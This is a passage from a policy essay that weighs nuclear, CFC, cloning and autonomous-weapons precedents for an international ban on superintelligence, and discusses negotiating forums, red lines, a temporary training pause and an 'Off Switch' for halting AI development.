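Scher lists further differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build AI. Powerful AI is useful for the same reasons it is dangerous, and people do not yet agree that it is dangerous. AI also involves much more money than CFCs did. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Nvidia's yearly sales are a fairer comparison, and they were still about 13 times the CFC market, at about $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

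Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". The nuclear treaties support that modest claim, since they show that rival governments can accept inspectors and numerical limits. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Four exceptions are a good record for a treaty with about 190 members, but by the advocates' own reasoning, even one exception to a ban on superintelligence would be too many.

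A list of successful treaties also cannot show how often attempts fail. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight agreements as models for limiting AI, and governments reached all eight. That selection suits the paper's purpose of studying how such agreements end. But an estimate of the chance of reaching an agreement should include the failures, including the campaign against autonomous weapons.

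The nuclear precedent began with a failure. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all atomic energy under international control. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* is more hopeful about this history because treaties on nuclear testing and proliferation eventually followed. An early failure need not be final, but the first test ban took until 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. By then four more countries had the bomb. Advocates of a superintelligence ban do not think the world would survive a similar delay.

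Sceptics choose their cases too. The Hoover Institution published an article arguing that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Aircraft and submarines fit this claim well. But the claim is hard to prove wrong, because whenever a ban holds, a sceptic can say that the weapon was never central. Poison gas, for example, seemed important enough in 1917. Nuclear weapons certainly became central, and no ban removed them, but most states able to build them agreed not to.

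Human cloning is a closer match in one respect, because the prohibition came first. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) lists it among existing red lines. Many countries forbid cloning people, and nobody is known to have done it, even without a binding worldwide treaty. But no government expects to win a war or get rich by cloning people. The GW Regulatory Studies Center also warns, citing the history of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, that ethical agreement without enforcement does little to stop one person who decides to go ahead alone. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, although most researchers thought such experiments irresponsible.

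The campaign against autonomous weapons seems the better guide to how governments would respond to a proposed superintelligence ban today. It concerns the same broad technology and many of the same governments, and its supporters also asked those governments to act early. The nuclear treaties are a better guide to what governments might accept if they became very afraid of AI. Finke assumes that the parties to an AI agreement would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in war. Advocates who rely on the nuclear precedent are therefore assuming a level of fear that they have yet to create among governments.

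### Forum, scope and timing

The Geneva campaign may be more useful for practical advice than for forecasts, because a single case can reveal a mistake even if it provides little evidence about the odds of success.

The clearest advice is about where to negotiate. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation of AWS* describes the Convention as a "regulatory ceiling" because of its consensus rule. Wan and colleagues recommend copying the Oslo talks on cluster munitions, which had a shared goal and a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included civil society groups.

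Only some of these changes would help with superintelligence. A shared goal and a deadline would be useful in any negotiation, and would have prevented much of the drift in the Geneva talks. Voting would do little, because a majority cannot make the United States or China stop developing superintelligence.

Chesterman discusses a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who is sceptical of bans on AI techniques. Most techniques have both civilian and military uses, or do not correspond to any particular harm. Maas thinks red lines have worked better, although governments must specify the harm they want to avoid. A red line on AI in the command of nuclear weapons seems to be gaining support. Chesterman thinks the most important missing red lines concern AI that nobody can control or contain. The experience in Geneva is a reason to start with one narrow prohibition of this kind, but a narrow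 rule might leave open other routes to superintelligence.

A ban might also be easier to accept if it were temporary. Finke recommends limiting AI training for a fixed period, while a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time in which a rival could build a large data centre. The option to withdraw would make signing less risky for a government, but it would also let the agreement collapse within months.

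Governments should build the means to carry out a ban before they agree that they need one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They think even people who oppose a halt today should want the ability to order one. In thirteen years of argument over autonomous weapons, governments built no inspection system that they could use if they changed their minds. A register of AI chips would let the US and Chinese governments act much sooner if they came to want a superintelligence ban, though it would not make them want one.
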